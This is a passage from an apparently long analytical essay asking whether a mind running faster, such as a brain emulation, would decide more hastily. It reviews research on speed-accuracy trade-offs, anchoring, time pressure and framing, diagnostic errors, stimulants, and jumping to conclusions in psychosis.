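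The best number of samples depends on the ratio of the time an action takes to the time one sample takes. Vul and colleagues guess that a ratio of about 10 is reasonable for most laboratory tasks. Below that, a single sample is best if a wrong answer loses as much as a right one gains. If the mind runs k times faster but its actions take as long as before, the ratio is k times larger, so the mind should take more samples.

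Suppose, as they do, that the probability of the first answer being right is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. A mind that takes an odd number n of samples and goes with the majority then errs at a rate of 1/4 + 1/(4(n + 2)). At a ratio of 8, it should take one sample, and it errs 33 per cent of the time. At k = 100, the ratio is 800, the best number of samples is 27, and the error rate is 26 per cent. More samples can't bring the rate below 25 per cent, because the remaining error comes from questions that the available evidence leaves uncertain. If the mind's actions speed up too, as they might in a simulated world, the ratio stays at 8 and the error rate stays at 33 per cent.

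### Anchoring as thinking stopped early

The same reasoning might explain a well-known bias. Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel of fortune and asked people whether the number of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel. They then asked for an estimate. People who had seen a high number gave higher estimates, although the wheel had nothing to do with Africa. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from the first number, called the anchor, and adjust too little from it.

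Lieder, Griffiths and Goodman (2012), in *Burn-in, bias, and the rationality of anchoring*, argue that a mind with limited speed may do best to stop adjusting while its answer is still biased towards the anchor. Lieder (2017), in *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, describes a mind that starts at the anchor and repeatedly considers a random change to its estimate. It always accepts a change that makes the estimate more plausible, but accepts one that makes it, say, half as plausible only half the time. After enough steps, the anchor no longer affects the answer. But each step takes time, so the mind stops sooner, while the answer is still biased towards the anchor.

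This is an example of resource-rational analysis, which works out the best method of thinking for a mind with limited time and computing power. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, apply the approach to human cognition in general. If the approach is right about anchoring, the bias is systematic but not permanent, and an emulation whose steps take less time should show less of it.

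Lieder, Griffiths and Huys (2018), in *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment*, tested whether people adjust less from an initial guess, or anchor, when the penalty for taking time is higher. They asked 30 people online to predict when a passenger would leave on a bus, given the timetable, the passenger's arrival time at the stop and ten earlier departure times. Participants lost 30 points for every second they took in some rounds, but had no time penalty in others. The researchers estimated each person's anchor from their answers and measured how far they moved from it towards the true time. After excluding six people who had misunderstood the task, they found that the time penalty cut the average adjustment from 50.7 to 31.0 per cent of the distance.

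In a second experiment, 43 people (after exclusions) were first asked whether the passenger would leave before or after a certain time, which served as the anchor. A late anchor moved the average prediction from about ten minutes past the scheduled departure to about twelve. Charging for time again reduced the adjustment, from 37.2 to 28.2 per cent. Penalising errors increased the adjustment in both experiments.

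The charge was for seconds on the clock, so 30 points a second would amount to 0.3 points per subjective second for a mind at k = 100. The theory therefore predicts that such a mind would adjust almost as far as people do when there is no charge for time. How much that would help is less clear. Even people who lost no points for time and many for errors moved only 57.8 per cent of the way in the first experiment. That doesn't show that they stopped too soon, because the true departure time was partly random, so nobody could have predicted it exactly. The experiments are good evidence that people think less when clock time loses them more points, but they didn't measure how accurate the same people would become with a hundred times longer to think.

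### How far to trust these models

All of these models simplify, and some of the simplifications favour the fast mind. The formula b·rⁿ assumes that every step removes the same fraction of the remaining error, but a person trying to prove a theorem may make no progress for weeks and then have an idea, or never have one. Drift-diffusion models were built for choices that take about a second and may not describe a year of research.

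They also assume that the evidence favours the correct answer. In a fuller version of the drift-diffusion model, the drift varies from one question to the next. On some questions it is negative, so thinking longer only makes the mind surer of the wrong answer. The error rate can't fall below the share of such questions. For one participant in the study by Bogacz and colleagues, the estimated values imply a share of only about six in ten thousand. If the drift's standard deviation equalled its mean, the share would be 16 per cent. Speeding up the mind evenly doesn't change this share, so the fast mind is no more prone to these errors, but it can't avoid them by thinking longer.

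People seldom reach perfect accuracy, even with unlimited time and every reason to be careful. Ratcliff attributes this to a ceiling on the running total of evidence. Bogacz and colleagues similarly note that their best thresholds for pauses of several minutes might require neurons to fire faster than they can. A one-second pause would feel that long to a mind with quite a modest speed-up, and a faithful emulation would have the same ceiling as the original brain.

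A fast mind also won't necessarily use the best stopping point. In an experiment by Myung and Busemeyer, people needed hundreds of trials to bring their thresholds close to the best value. A newly sped-up mind would start with the habits it had learned at k = 1. If it was used to stopping after a set amount of evidence or number of steps, its error rate would at first stay the same, and would fall only as it learned that deliberating longer now lost it less reward. While learning, it would probably err towards setting the threshold too high, since a threshold slightly too high loses less reward than one too low by the same amount.

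A theory that explains biases as sensible ways to save effort may be hard to disprove, since almost any shortfall looks optimal if thinking takes enough effort. The bus experiments partly address this problem, because the researchers set the costs themselves and predicted which way people would change. Vul and colleagues tested the idea more broadly, using 25 published studies in which people repeatedly predicted one of two outcomes. Across the studies, people behaved as if they took more samples when more money was at stake, with a correlation of 0.61. But Vul and colleagues inferred the number of samples from people's choices, and the studies differed in many other ways.

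Lieder and colleagues note that they tested only two levels of cost, so people might simply switch between a quick way of estimating and a slow one rather than adjust their thinking gradually. If so, a fast mind would gain once, when it switched to the slow way, and further increases in k would not help.

A rival explanation of anchoring is that the anchor brings to mind facts that agree with it. If so, more steps of thought would help only if they brought up different facts. This would explain why financial rewards have often failed to reduce the effect of anchors that an experimenter supplies. The 2018 experiments are some evidence against it, since the rewards did change people's answers.

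A mind that decides by imagining a few possible outcomes can do well on average and still miss a rare disaster. Vul and colleagues give the example of Russian roulette, where five of the six outcomes are harmless. A player who imagines one outcome misses the bullet five times out of six, while one who imagines 27 misses it less than 1 per cent of the time. But if the chance of disaster is one in a thousand, someone who imagines 27 outcomes still misses it 97 per cent of the time. A faster mind can imagine more outcomes in the same time, but whether it imagines enough depends on whether it keeps going when the stakes are high.

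### Which clock does the stopping rule follow?

Whether a mind makes more mistakes when it runs faster depends on how it decides when to stop thinking. If it stops after a fixed amount of subjective time and its evidence arrives at the world's pace, it makes more mistakes the faster it runs. If it stops at an external deadline and its own thinking is the bottleneck, it makes fewer. If it stops once it has a certain amount of evidence, its error rate doesn't change.

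Real people seem to use some mixture of these, and the mixture may depend on how bored they are. A mind at k = 1,000 that receives one bead a second is in the same position as an ordinary person who receives one every seventeen minutes, so how the fast mind would behave depends on how patient ordinary people are. Few people would wait ten hours to reduce their chance of error in a guessing game to 3.8 per cent.

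If boredom is a process in the brain, an evenly sped-up mind gets bored no sooner in subjective time, but it needs more patience because outside events seem to take longer. People can wait a long time for evidence that matters. A doctor who needs three days for a bacterial culture doesn't usually get bored and guess on the second day, because she has other patients to see and a rule that she must base her decision on the result. At k = 1,000, she would experience those three days as more than eight years, and nobody knows whether she would still follow the rule.

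An operator could pause an emulation, unlike a person, after each bead and restart it when the next one arrived. The mind would then experience 37 beads with no wait between them. Slowing it to k = 1 during each wait would have nearly the same effect. Either method would remove the boredom without changing how the mind weighs evidence, but someone would have to set it up.

In a changing world, a fast mind also loses less by taking time to think. Vul and colleagues note that further thought becomes less useful if a situation changes while somebody thinks about it. At k = 1,000, a minute of thought takes 0.06 seconds, during which most situations hardly change.

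Effort is harder to deal with, because it comes from thinking, and a pause between thoughts may not prevent it. Vul and colleagues suggest that each sample may take energy, metabolism and effort as well as time. An emulation doesn't burn sugar, but if the feeling of effort is part of how the brain works, a faithful emulation would feel it after the same number of steps as the original. An operator who removed the feeling might also change when the mind gives up, and then it would not be quite the same mind. The computer's owner also pays for the electricity used in every simulated second, however quickly that second passes.

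The effort each step takes stays the same as k rises. In the earlier example, suppose that at k = 1 effort makes up a tenth of the penalty for each step and delay makes up the rest. At k = 100 the best stopping point comes after about 43 steps instead of 66 and leaves an error of about 1.0 instead of 0.095. However fast the mind runs, the error at the best stopping point never falls below 0.95. If the whole penalty is effort, the mind stops after 22 steps at any speed, with the same error of 9.5 that the original person accepted.

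## What happens to people who are made to think fast?

Most research on fast thinking uses deadlines. Like the human radiologist with eighteen seconds for an X-ray, people in these experiments have to skip steps that an evenly sped-up mind would complete. The results are therefore relevant to such a mind only if some of the extra mistakes have another cause, such as stress or a change of mood.

In 1911 the psychologist Henmon asked people which of two nearly equal lines was longer, and found that their accuracy varied with the time they took. *The speed-accuracy tradeoff* (Heitz, 2014) traces research on choices back to this experiment and cites the same trade-off in monkeys, bumblebees and house-hunting ants. Henmon's subjects set their own pace, but later researchers changed it with instructions, payments for speed or deadlines. Heitz and Engle, for example, gave people between 200 and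 700 milliseconds to identify the middle letter in a row such as HHSHH. When the middle letter differed from the others, as it does here, the fastest answers were wrong about half the time. With more time, accuracy rose faster for people with good working memory, but those with poor working memory eventually did about as well.

Some hurried answers are pure guesses, which could explain the loss of accuracy. To rule this out, Reed let people answer only when the image vanished, at a moment they couldn't predict. Their accuracy still depended on how long they had. Heitz points out that people begin every such trial in the same frame of mind, so an early signal cuts their processing short. Dambacher and Hübner later tested the same people with deadlines and with unpredictable signals. Accuracy rose with time in much the same way under both, but was lower overall with the signals. In simple tasks,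 much of the harm seems to come from missing steps that an evenly sped-up mind would still complete.

Deadlines can also change someone's state before they start a task. When monkeys expect to have to answer quickly, their neurons' baseline firing is different, which Heitz gives as an example of preparing in advance. A sped-up mind might prepare the same way if it believed it was short of time, even if it had plenty.

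### What people skip when they have one second

A framing effect occurs when people choose differently between the same options because the options are worded differently. Guo, Trueblood and Diederich tested whether time pressure makes this effect larger in *Thinking Fast Increases Framing Effects in Risky Decision-making* (2016), a working paper that *Psychological Science* published the following year. They gave 195 students imaginary sums of money, such as $78, and asked them to choose between keeping a sure amount and taking a gamble. For the $78, the gamble gave a 26 per cent chance of keeping everything and otherwise left nothing. The sure option read "Keep $20" on some trials and "Lose $58" on others, both of which left the student with $20.

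Without a time limit, students took the gamble 40 per cent of the time when the sure option was a gain and 59 per cent of the time when it was a loss. With one second to choose, the figures were 31 and 65 per cent, so the gap grew from 19 percentage points to 34. The instructions might have contributed, because students read "Respond quickly" on the timed trials and, in most versions, "Maximize your money" on the others. Guo and colleagues removed that difference in two further experiments with small real payments. Among 13 people, the gap rose from 13 points to 18 under time pressure. Among 52 others, it was 4 points with three seconds to choose and 14 with one.

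Roberts, Teoh and Hutcherson (2021), in *Time to Pay Attention*, repeated the experiment while tracking the eyes of 40 students. The students looked at the options 4.8 times on average before choosing when they had no time limit, and 1.5 times when they had one second. They chose after a single look on 54 per cent of the timed trials, compared with 12 per cent of the untimed ones. They rarely chose an option they hadn't looked at.

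Under the deadline, students also looked first at a sure gain more often, probably because they could pick out its colour from the corner of their eye. If the first option they saw seemed good enough, they tended to take it without checking the other. Their rate of gambling fell from 52 to 34 per cent when the sure option was a gain, but stayed at 64 per cent when it was a loss. Roberts and colleagues conclude that hurried people search for information sensibly given the time limit, and that this shortened search is enough to explain the larger framing effect. That explanation doesn't require thought itself to become less reliable at higher speed.

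People do work a little faster under pressure. In *How Time Pressure Amplifies Framing Effects in Risky Decision-Making*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 26 students in a similar task and found that a one-second limit made their looks shorter as well as fewer. But a shorter look probably takes in less, so the students were probably not just doing the same steps in less time.

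The unhurried students in the first experiment by Guo and colleagues took 2.1 seconds on average. An emulation of one of them running at k = 4 would have four subjective seconds before a one-second deadline, enough for the usual comparison on most trials. If the missing looks caused the hurried students' extra bias, the emulation's framing effect should be close to the 19 points found in students with no deadline.

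### Hurry doesn't always add bias

Comparing hurried people only with people who have to wait can mislead, because waiting may have its own effect. Kirchler, Andersson and colleagues (2017), in *The effect of fast and slow decisions on risk taking*, asked about 1,700 people in Sweden, the United States and Austria to choose between sure amounts and even-odds gambles. Some had at most seven seconds to answer, while others had to wait seven or twenty seconds before answering. When the choice was between losses, the hurried group gambled 53 per cent of the time and the delayed group 46 per cent, so haste seemed to make people reckless.

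The last experiment, with 606 students, included a third group who could answer whenever they liked. When facing losses, these students gambled 45.4 per cent of the time, compared with 45.3 per cent for the hurried group and 39.5 per cent for the students who had to wait. So for losses, the forced delay changed people's choices but the deadline didn't. Seven seconds may have been enough time for such an easy question. The results for gains were less clear, because the hurried and delayed groups gambled equally often and the free group gambled somewhat more.

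Kirchler and colleagues also found signs of random error. Depending on the experiment, 17 to 29 per cent of hurried people gave inconsistent answers, compared with 3 to 15 per cent of those who had to wait. For example, someone might choose a sure four euros over the gamble but then choose the gamble over a sure five. Such inconsistency is better evidence of mistakes than a change in how often people gamble, because a taste for risk can't justify it. In the last experiment, the estimated noise in choices between gains was also higher under the deadline than with no time rule.

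Other experiments have found that a deadline leaves the framing effect unchanged or weakens it. *High But Not Low Probability of Gain Elicits a Positive Feeling* describes a pre-test with 40 people in which a four-second limit made no difference, though a test with groups of 20 could easily miss a modest effect. Guo and colleagues cite work by Svenson and Benson in which a 40-second limit reduced framing effects. Gong and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of four decades of research in which the effect of time pressure on risky choices varied widely with the task and the wording.

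Some biases take time to develop. Shoppers choosing between two cameras may come to favour one if the shop adds a third that is clearly worse than that one but not clearly worse than the other. Psychologists call this the attraction effect. *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value* describes an experiment by Pettibone in which people had two, four, six or eight seconds to view three options. The effect was weaker when they had less time. A sped-up mind facing the same deadline would have time to compare all three options, so it could show more of this bias than a hurried human.

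It is easier to tell whether hurrying does harm when questions have a correct answer. One example is the argument that all flowers need water, roses need water, and therefore roses are flowers. The conclusion is true but doesn't follow, since the same reasoning would show that dogs, which also need water, are flowers. People often accept such arguments because they believe the conclusion, a tendency called belief bias. A ten-second time limit substantially increases this bias and reduces the number of correct answers.

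Thompson (2018) presents evidence that people can quickly reach answers based on either belief or logic. This challenges the usual explanation that a deadline cuts off logic because people judge by belief quickly and by logic slowly. A ten-second limit does harm either way, but the harm may not come from losing a separate, slower kind of reasoning. It is also unclear how often people who are free to deliberate would correct their first answer.

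Hurried people may give whichever answer comes to mind most easily. In *Investigating the origin and consequences of endogenous default options*, time pressure made people more likely to choose the safe option when a lottery involved gains and the risky one when it involved losses. The easiest answer can also be the most flattering. For *Rushing to appear virtuous*, researchers told 1,500 Americans to answer a questionnaire either quickly or slowly, and the quick group gave more socially desirable answers. The same answers would come easily to an evenly sped-up mind, but it would have more subjective time to reconsider them before the same deadline.

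### Settling on a first impression

Jumping to conclusions about people is closer to what we usually mean by haste. Kruglanski and Freund (1983), in *The freezing and un-freezing of lay inferences*, proposed that people under time pressure lose sight of plausible alternatives and of evidence against their current view, an effect they called "epistemic freezing". They expected time pressure to strengthen first impressions, ethnic stereotyping and anchoring, and expected the fear of an embarrassing mistake to weaken all three. Their three experiments involved 200 high-school students and 144 trainee teachers.

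A follow-up, *The Freezing and Unfreezing of Impressional Primacy*, reports that three more experiments confirmed the same predictions for first impressions. One experiment varied both the time pressure and how much a mistaken judgement would harm the person being judged. How firmly people held to their first impressions therefore depended partly on what they thought was at stake, not just on how long they had.

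*Motivated closing of the mind* (Kruglanski and Webster, 1996) describes a "need for closure", a desire to reach a definite answer soon and then keep it. Its strength varies between people and situations, and a mind could have a strong need for closure at any speed. Tiredness can have a similar effect even without a deadline. *On Leaping to Conclusions When Feeling Tired* found that students who had just sat a long university exam relied more on their first impressions of a person than rested students did. The difference disappeared when the researchers held the students accountable for their judgements.

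At k = 1,000, an emulation would finish a three-hour exam in eleven seconds and be as tired as a student after three hours. If its operator gave it more work straight away, it would probably rely on first impressions more than a rested person would. A supervisor who watched only the external clock might blame its speed rather than its tiredness. The emulation could get eight hours' sleep in 29 seconds of external time.

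### Doctors in a hurry

Doctors call it "premature closure" when someone settles on a diagnosis and stops considering reasonable alternatives. In *Diagnostic Error in Internal Medicine*, Graber, Franklin and Gordon (2005) reviewed 100 cases of diagnostic error and found that premature closure was the most common fault in the doctors' thinking. But reviewers who know the true diagnosis may too easily conclude that a doctor stopped too soon.

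In *The Relationship Between Response Time and Diagnostic Accuracy*, Sherbino, Dore and colleagues (2012) asked 75 junior doctors to diagnose 25 written cases and found that faster diagnoses were more often correct. But the doctors set their own pace, and presumably answered quickly when they recognised the illness and slowly when the case puzzled them, so the result doesn't mean that hurrying would have helped.

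Norman, Sherbino and colleagues (2014), in *The Etiology of Diagnostic Errors*, told 96 junior doctors to diagnose cases as quickly as possible without making mistakes, and told 108 others, a year later, to be careful and thorough. The quick group spent 69 seconds on each case and the careful group 89 seconds, but their accuracy was almost identical, at 44.5 and 45.0 per cent. In both groups, wrong diagnoses took about 17 seconds longer than correct ones.

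Time pressure made junior doctors' diagnoses less accurate in an experiment by ALQahtani, Rotgans and colleagues (2016), *Does Time Pressure Have a Negative Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy?* The researchers led some of the 42 doctors to believe that they were falling behind schedule. Those doctors spent about 96 seconds on each case and had an accuracy of 33 per cent, while the rest spent 152 seconds and had an accuracy of 51 per cent.

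These results are compatible. Norman's quick group spent about a fifth less time than the careful group, and because it had no time limit, its members could still slow down for a difficult case. They may have skipped only the rereading that would have changed nothing. The doctors who believed they were behind spent over a third less time and also had a reason to worry. The cases also differed, so nobody can say how much of the harm came from lost time and how much from worry.

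An emulated doctor running at k = 2 would have 192 subjective seconds in the 96 seconds that the hurried doctors spent on a case. That is 40 more than the unhurried doctors used, so it would not need to skip anything. But it would also be told that it was falling behind, and if anxiety caused some of the hurried doctors' mistakes, it would probably still make those.

Experience matters too, because a doctor who recognises an illness needs fewer steps to identify it. *Cognitive Miracles* quotes the psychologist Robin Hogarth's advice to trust intuition when past experience is representative of the present case and came with plenty of valid feedback. A dermatologist who has seen a thousand similar rashes, and learned what most of them turned out to be, can reasonably answer in seconds, but would be guessing if asked to identify an unfamiliar tropical disease as quickly.

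### Attempts to quicken thought itself

A few experiments have tried to speed up people's thoughts rather than give them less time to decide. Chandler and Pronin did this in *Fast Thought Speed Induces Risk Taking* (2012). According to The Wall Street Journal's *Week in Ideas*, 36 students read sentences aloud, either at about twice their ordinary speed or much more slowly. They then played a computer game in which each puff of air into a balloon earned five cents, but the player lost the money if the balloon burst. The fast readers pumped more and burst more balloons. In a second experiment, 52 students watched film clips with similar content but quick, medium or slow cutting. Those who saw the quick cuts reported stronger intentions to smoke marijuana, play drinking games or have unprotected sex, and played down the dangers.

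The samples were small. If the first experiment had eighteen students in each group, the true difference between groups would have had to be nearly a full standard deviation for the experiment to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. That is a large effect for a few minutes of reading aloud. Pumping more isn't always a mistake, because most people in the usual version of the balloon game stop too early to earn as much as they could, and a bolder player may do better. The second experiment measured what students said they were likely to do rather than what they did.

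Fast reading probably doesn't speed up thought in the relevant sense either. A student who reads twice as many words a minute has half as long to process each sentence, but their neurons still work at their normal pace. This is more like working to a deadline than having every part of the mind sped up equally.

Mood could also explain why people made to think fast take more risks. Pronin had already found that fast thinking puts people in a good mood, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Think Fast! Take Risks!*. In that earlier work, *Manic Thinking* (2006), Pronin and Wegner had people read cheerful or depressing statements at a fast or slow pace. The fast readers felt happier and more energetic even when the statements were depressing, and people who feel that way may take more risks whatever the speed of their thoughts. Speed alone would not lift the mood of an evenly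 sped-up emulation, because its thoughts would seem to it to pass at the ordinary rate.

Pronin and Wegner's title refers to mania, the state of high mood and energy that occurs in bipolar disorder. People in a manic episode often say that their thoughts are racing, and many spend recklessly or take other serious risks. Fast thinking may not be what leads them to do this, because mania also brings inflated confidence, distractibility and very little sleep, any of which could impair judgement.

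Racing thoughts don't necessarily lead to fast decisions. In *Decision-making cognition in mania and depression*, Murphy, Rubinsztein and colleagues (2001) asked patients to bet points on which colour of box hid a token. The manic patients took longer to decide than healthy people and still made worse choices. Their thoughts may have come quickly, but apparently fewer of them helped with the decision. Speeding up the whole mind evenly wouldn't have this effect, because the same thoughts would follow one another in the same order.

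Stimulant drugs are another candidate, because people take them to work faster or longer. Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023), in *Not so smart*, gave 40 healthy adults methylphenidate, dextroamphetamine, modafinil or a placebo in four sessions at least a week apart. Neither the participants nor the session staff knew which one the participants had taken. The participants then had up to four minutes to find the most valuable combination of items that a knapsack could hold, given each item's weight and value. This is essentially the problem that Hong and Stauffer gave to monkeys, with a weight limit in place of the limit on juice.

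The drugs made people work more. They spent about 29 seconds longer on each problem on methylphenidate and about 19 seconds longer on dextroamphetamine. On both drugs, they moved items in or out of the knapsack six or seven more times. Modafinil had smaller effects that could have been chance. The extra work didn't help. People found the best combination about half the time with or without a drug, and the average value of their knapsacks fell slightly on the drugs. Each move added less value than on the placebo, and the first full knapsack they tried had less in common with the best one. People who had gained an above-average amount per move on the placebo tended to fall below average on a drug.

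Bowman and colleagues conclude that the drugs increased motivation but made people less systematic. It is unclear whether the drugs made people faster, because participants made more moves but also spent more time. The time limit ran out in only about 1 per cent of attempts, so a shortage of time can't explain why their moves were worse.

Methylphenidate and dextroamphetamine raise the activity of noradrenaline, a chemical the brain uses to regulate arousal. Most of the brain's supply comes from a small region of the brainstem called the locus coeruleus. *Regulation of the decision threshold by the locus coeruleus* links that region to how much evidence an animal needs before it chooses. The researchers trained 32 rats to work out which of two ports was more likely to flash, and most of the rats did better when they waited for more flashes. If noradrenaline has a similar role in people, someone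 who took a stimulant to think faster might instead change how much evidence they wait for.

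## Do people who think quickly decide on less evidence?

Deadlines show what happens when people have to skip steps, but some people naturally think quickly. If thinking quickly made people hasty, these people would decide on less evidence than others and give up on hard problems sooner.

People with shorter reaction times tend to have higher general intelligence, according to a meta-analysis of 172 studies and 53,542 participants cited in *Learning how network structure shapes decision-making for bio-inspired computing* (Schirner, Deco and Ritter, 2023). But tests of simple speed are usually easy enough that anyone would get everything right given enough time, so they can't show whether quick people stop too soon on a problem that takes minutes to work out.

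### Easy puzzles and hard ones

Schirner and colleagues looked for an answer in data from the Human Connectome Project, an American programme that scanned the brains of healthy adults aged 22 to 35 and tested their abilities. The 1,176 participants had taken a matrix reasoning test, 24 visual puzzles in which they had to work out the rules behind a pattern. The puzzles got steadily harder and had no time limit, but the test ended after five wrong answers in a row.

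People who solved more puzzles took longer over their correct answers (correlation 0.72). Much of this could be because people who do well reach the harder puzzles, which take anyone longer. Schirner and colleagues therefore compared times on each puzzle separately. High scorers were faster than low scorers on the first eight puzzles and slower on the other sixteen. Bernstein Network's *Intelligent brains take longer to solve difficult problems* (2023), a press release about the study, compares the easy puzzles to braking at a red light and the hard ones to working out the best route on a map.

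The participants had also taken two tests of simple speed. People who were quick on these tests solved slightly more matrix puzzles (correlations of 0.23 and 0.16), but their speed was almost unrelated to the time they spent on each correct answer (0.03 and −0.04). Here too, quick people may have reached more of the puzzles that take longer, which would raise their average time. After adjusting for the number of puzzles solved, the correlations are about −0.20 and −0.23, so among people with equal scores, the quick ones took somewhat less time. We would expect this if they did much the same thinking at a higher speed, and it gives no sign that they were careless.

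The people who solved the most puzzles did not rush the hard ones, but the results for those are less clear than the press release's title suggests. Schirner and colleagues timed only correct answers, which can include quick, lucky guesses. If low scorers guessed more often on the hard puzzles, their correct answers would look fast even if they reasoned slowly. Motivation might also matter, since people who care about the test may persist longer and score higher.

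### Brain models that commit early

To explain these differences, Schirner and colleagues built computer models of 650 participants' brains. Each model had 379 regions, connected according to a scan of that person's nerve fibres. An algorithm adjusted the balance of excitation and inhibition between regions until activity in the simulated regions rose and fell together about as much as it did in the person's brain at rest.

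The researchers then added a small decision circuit with two rival groups of neurons in the prefrontal cortex and two in the parietal cortex, further back in the brain. Each group favoured one of two options and inhibited its rival. The circuit chose an option when one of the prefrontal groups reached 40 spikes a second.

When the inputs to the parietal groups were poorly synchronised, the circuit tended to decide early and make more mistakes. More synchrony made it more accurate and, up to a point, slower. Weaker input also made it slower and more accurate. Models based on people with high matrix scores tended to decide more slowly and more accurately than those based on low scorers.

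The evidence from real brains is much weaker. Participants whose brain regions were more synchronised at rest tended to take longer over their correct answers, but the correlation was only 0.13, accounting for less than 2 per cent of the variation. Synchrony had almost no correlation with general intelligence (0.02). The simulated results also depended on which regions supplied the circuit's input. Matrix scores were significantly linked to decision time for 57 of the 90 possible pairs of regions, but to accuracy for only 19. Schirner and colleagues acknowledge that their mechanism may be one of infinitely many that could explain the data.

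Even if the mechanism is right, it doesn't imply that a faster brain would be hastier. The circuits that decided hastily received poorly synchronised input but didn't run on a faster clock, and speeding up every part of the brain equally wouldn't change the synchrony.

The speed-up would have to apply to the circuit's threshold too, though. The excitatory neurons in the whole-brain models fire about four times a second on average. At k = 10, they would fire 40 times per second of external time. If the threshold stayed at 40 spikes per external second, this background activity would be enough to trigger a decision without any evidence.

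### Quick answers and quick thinking

A person may have a short reaction time because they think quickly, settle for less evidence or press the button faster. The drift-diffusion model separates these causes by estimating a person's drift, their threshold (here called caution) and the time they take to see the question and respond.

Von Krause, Radev and Voss (2022), in *Mental speed is high until age 60*, fitted the model to data from 1,185,882 people aged 10 to 80 who had taken an online test of racial bias. Participants sorted words and pictures into categories by pressing one of two keys. The researchers treated the test as 120 simple decisions and ignored what it was meant to reveal about bias.

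Reaction times were shortest at about age 19 and then lengthened, but drift rose until about 30 and stayed nearly level until about 60. People in their thirties and forties answered more slowly than people of 20 because they required more evidence and took longer to see and respond, not because they thought more slowly. Caution was lowest at about 18, when answers were nearly the fastest but drift had not yet peaked.

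On the harder half of the test, the threshold rose by about 0.5 between the ages of 18 and 65. The average threshold was 1.91 and the average drift 1.58, which implies an error rate of 4.7 per cent. Adding 0.5 to that threshold without changing the drift would reduce the error rate to 2.2 per cent. A person can therefore become slower and more accurate while processing evidence at the same speed.

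The model's measure of caution, the threshold, would be misleading for a sped-up mind. Von Krause and colleagues follow the usual practice of fixing the noise at 1 and measuring drift and threshold relative to it. Speeding up a mind evenly by a factor of k multiplies the drift by k and the noise by √k. When the noise is rescaled to 1, the drift is √k times as large as before and the threshold is divided by √k. A psychologist who fitted this model to an emulation running 100 times as fast as the original person would find ten times the drift and a tenth of the caution. But the emulation would have the same error rate as the person, because that depends on the drift multiplied by the threshold, which the speed-up leaves unchanged.

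Between ages 30 and 60, drift stayed nearly level while caution rose. If every process had slowed by the same factor, drift would have fallen in the same proportion as caution rose, so the slowing over those years is not simply an even speed-up in reverse.

The study compared people of different ages at one time, so it can't show how any individual changed. It also excluded about 79,000 people who made no mistakes, some of whom were probably very cautious. Drift may also be less stable in other tasks. *Do Non-Decision Times Mediate the Association between Age and Intelligence* reports that drift averaged across a range of tasks rose until about 30, then declined steadily until about 60.

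### When two beads are enough

The beads task measures more directly how much evidence people want before they name a jar. In *Rationale and protocol for a systematic review and meta-analysis*, Taylor, Hutton and Dudley (2014) identify a 1988 study by Huq, Garety and Hemsley as the first published use of the task with people with psychosis, a condition in which someone loses touch with reality. Patients with delusions tended to ask for fewer beads than other people.

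Psychologists usually say that someone who decides after one or two beads has a jumping-to-conclusions bias. Taylor and colleagues report that, by this standard, about 40 to 70 per cent of people with delusions have the bias, compared with 10 to 20 per cent of other people. Whether such a decision is premature depends on the mix of beads in the jars. Two beads of the same colour justify 97 per cent confidence with the traditional 85:15 jars, but less with more even mixtures. The table gives the probability that the jar is the one with more beads of the colour drawn.

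| Mixture in the jars | After one bead | After two of the same colour | After three of the same colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60:40 | 60% | 69% | 77% |
| 80:20 | 80% | 94% | 98% |
| 85:15 | 85% | 97% | 99% |

After two red beads from one of the 85:15 jars, a third bead can't change a sensible person's answer, because even if it is the other colour, red will still be ahead. They would need at least three beads of the other colour to change their mind. Their chance of error is already only about 3%, so waiting for more beads can reduce it by at most three percentage points. With 60:40 jars, one colour needs a lead of nine to give the same confidence, so someone who stops after two beads may well be deciding too soon.

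So and Kwok (2015), in *Jumping to Conclusions Style along the Continuum of Delusions*, gave both versions to 28 patients with delusions and 67 people with no history of psychiatric illness. The patients took an average of 1.8 beads from the 85:15 jars and 2.3 from the 60:40 jars. The others took several more beads from the 60:40 jars than from the 85:15 jars. The patients seem to have stopped after a small number of beads, almost regardless of how much evidence those beads gave.

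Stopping early doesn't explain all of the patients' mistakes. Everyone saw the same sequence of beads from the 85:15 jars. It began with three orange beads and orange stayed ahead throughout, so anyone who followed the evidence would have named the mostly orange jar, whenever they stopped. Yet 21 per cent of the patients gave the wrong answer. They may have misunderstood the task or chosen partly at random, and in either case more beads might not have helped.

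### The price of another bead

Even with weak evidence, stopping early can be sensible if waiting has a large downside. Ermakova, Gileadi and colleagues (2019), in *Cost Evaluation During Decision-Making in Patients at Early Stages of Psychosis*, replaced the beads with fish from two lakes. In one lake 60 per cent of the fish were black, and in the other 60 per cent were gold. The participants, 31 people with early symptoms of psychosis and 31 healthy volunteers, could see up to 20 fish before deciding which lake they came from.

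When looking at more fish loses no points, the ideal player looks at all 20 and chooses correctly about 84 per cent of the time. In another round, the right lake earns 100 points, the wrong one loses 100, and each fish after the first takes away five. Here the ideal player stops as soon as one colour leads by two, with only a 69 per cent chance of being right. By the usual definition, this player would sometimes have a jumping-to-conclusions bias, even though waiting for more fish would lose more points, on average, than the extra accuracy would gain.

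The patients looked at fewer fish than the volunteers overall, but the difference shrank as fish became more expensive. A model of the choices made when fish were free suggested that the patients treated each fish as more expensive than the volunteers did. The evidence that they also chose more randomly was weaker. An earlier study of people with long-standing schizophrenia concluded instead that random choice better explained why they decided early, so the cause may change as the illness develops.

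Neither explanation involves fast thinking. A patient who finds the task unpleasant, or is embarrassed to keep asking for more evidence, may stop after two fish even if they think slowly. A sped-up mind would have the same problem only if its speed made waiting harder to bear.

### Delusions, intelligence and speed

Researchers have studied the bias mainly because it might help explain delusions. Someone who accepts an idea on little evidence may be more likely to believe that strangers are following them. Dudley and colleagues' meta-analysis of 55 studies found that people with psychosis asked for 1.4 to 1.7 fewer beads than others. The link with delusions is less certain. *Fast and slow thinking in distressing delusions* describes a review of 61 studies that concluded the bias was probably specific to delusions. But *Jumping to conclusions, general intelligence, and psychosis liability*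 (Tripoli, Quattrone and colleagues, 2021) reports that most meta-analyses, including Dudley's and one by Ross and colleagues, show a clear link with psychosis and only a weak one with delusions.

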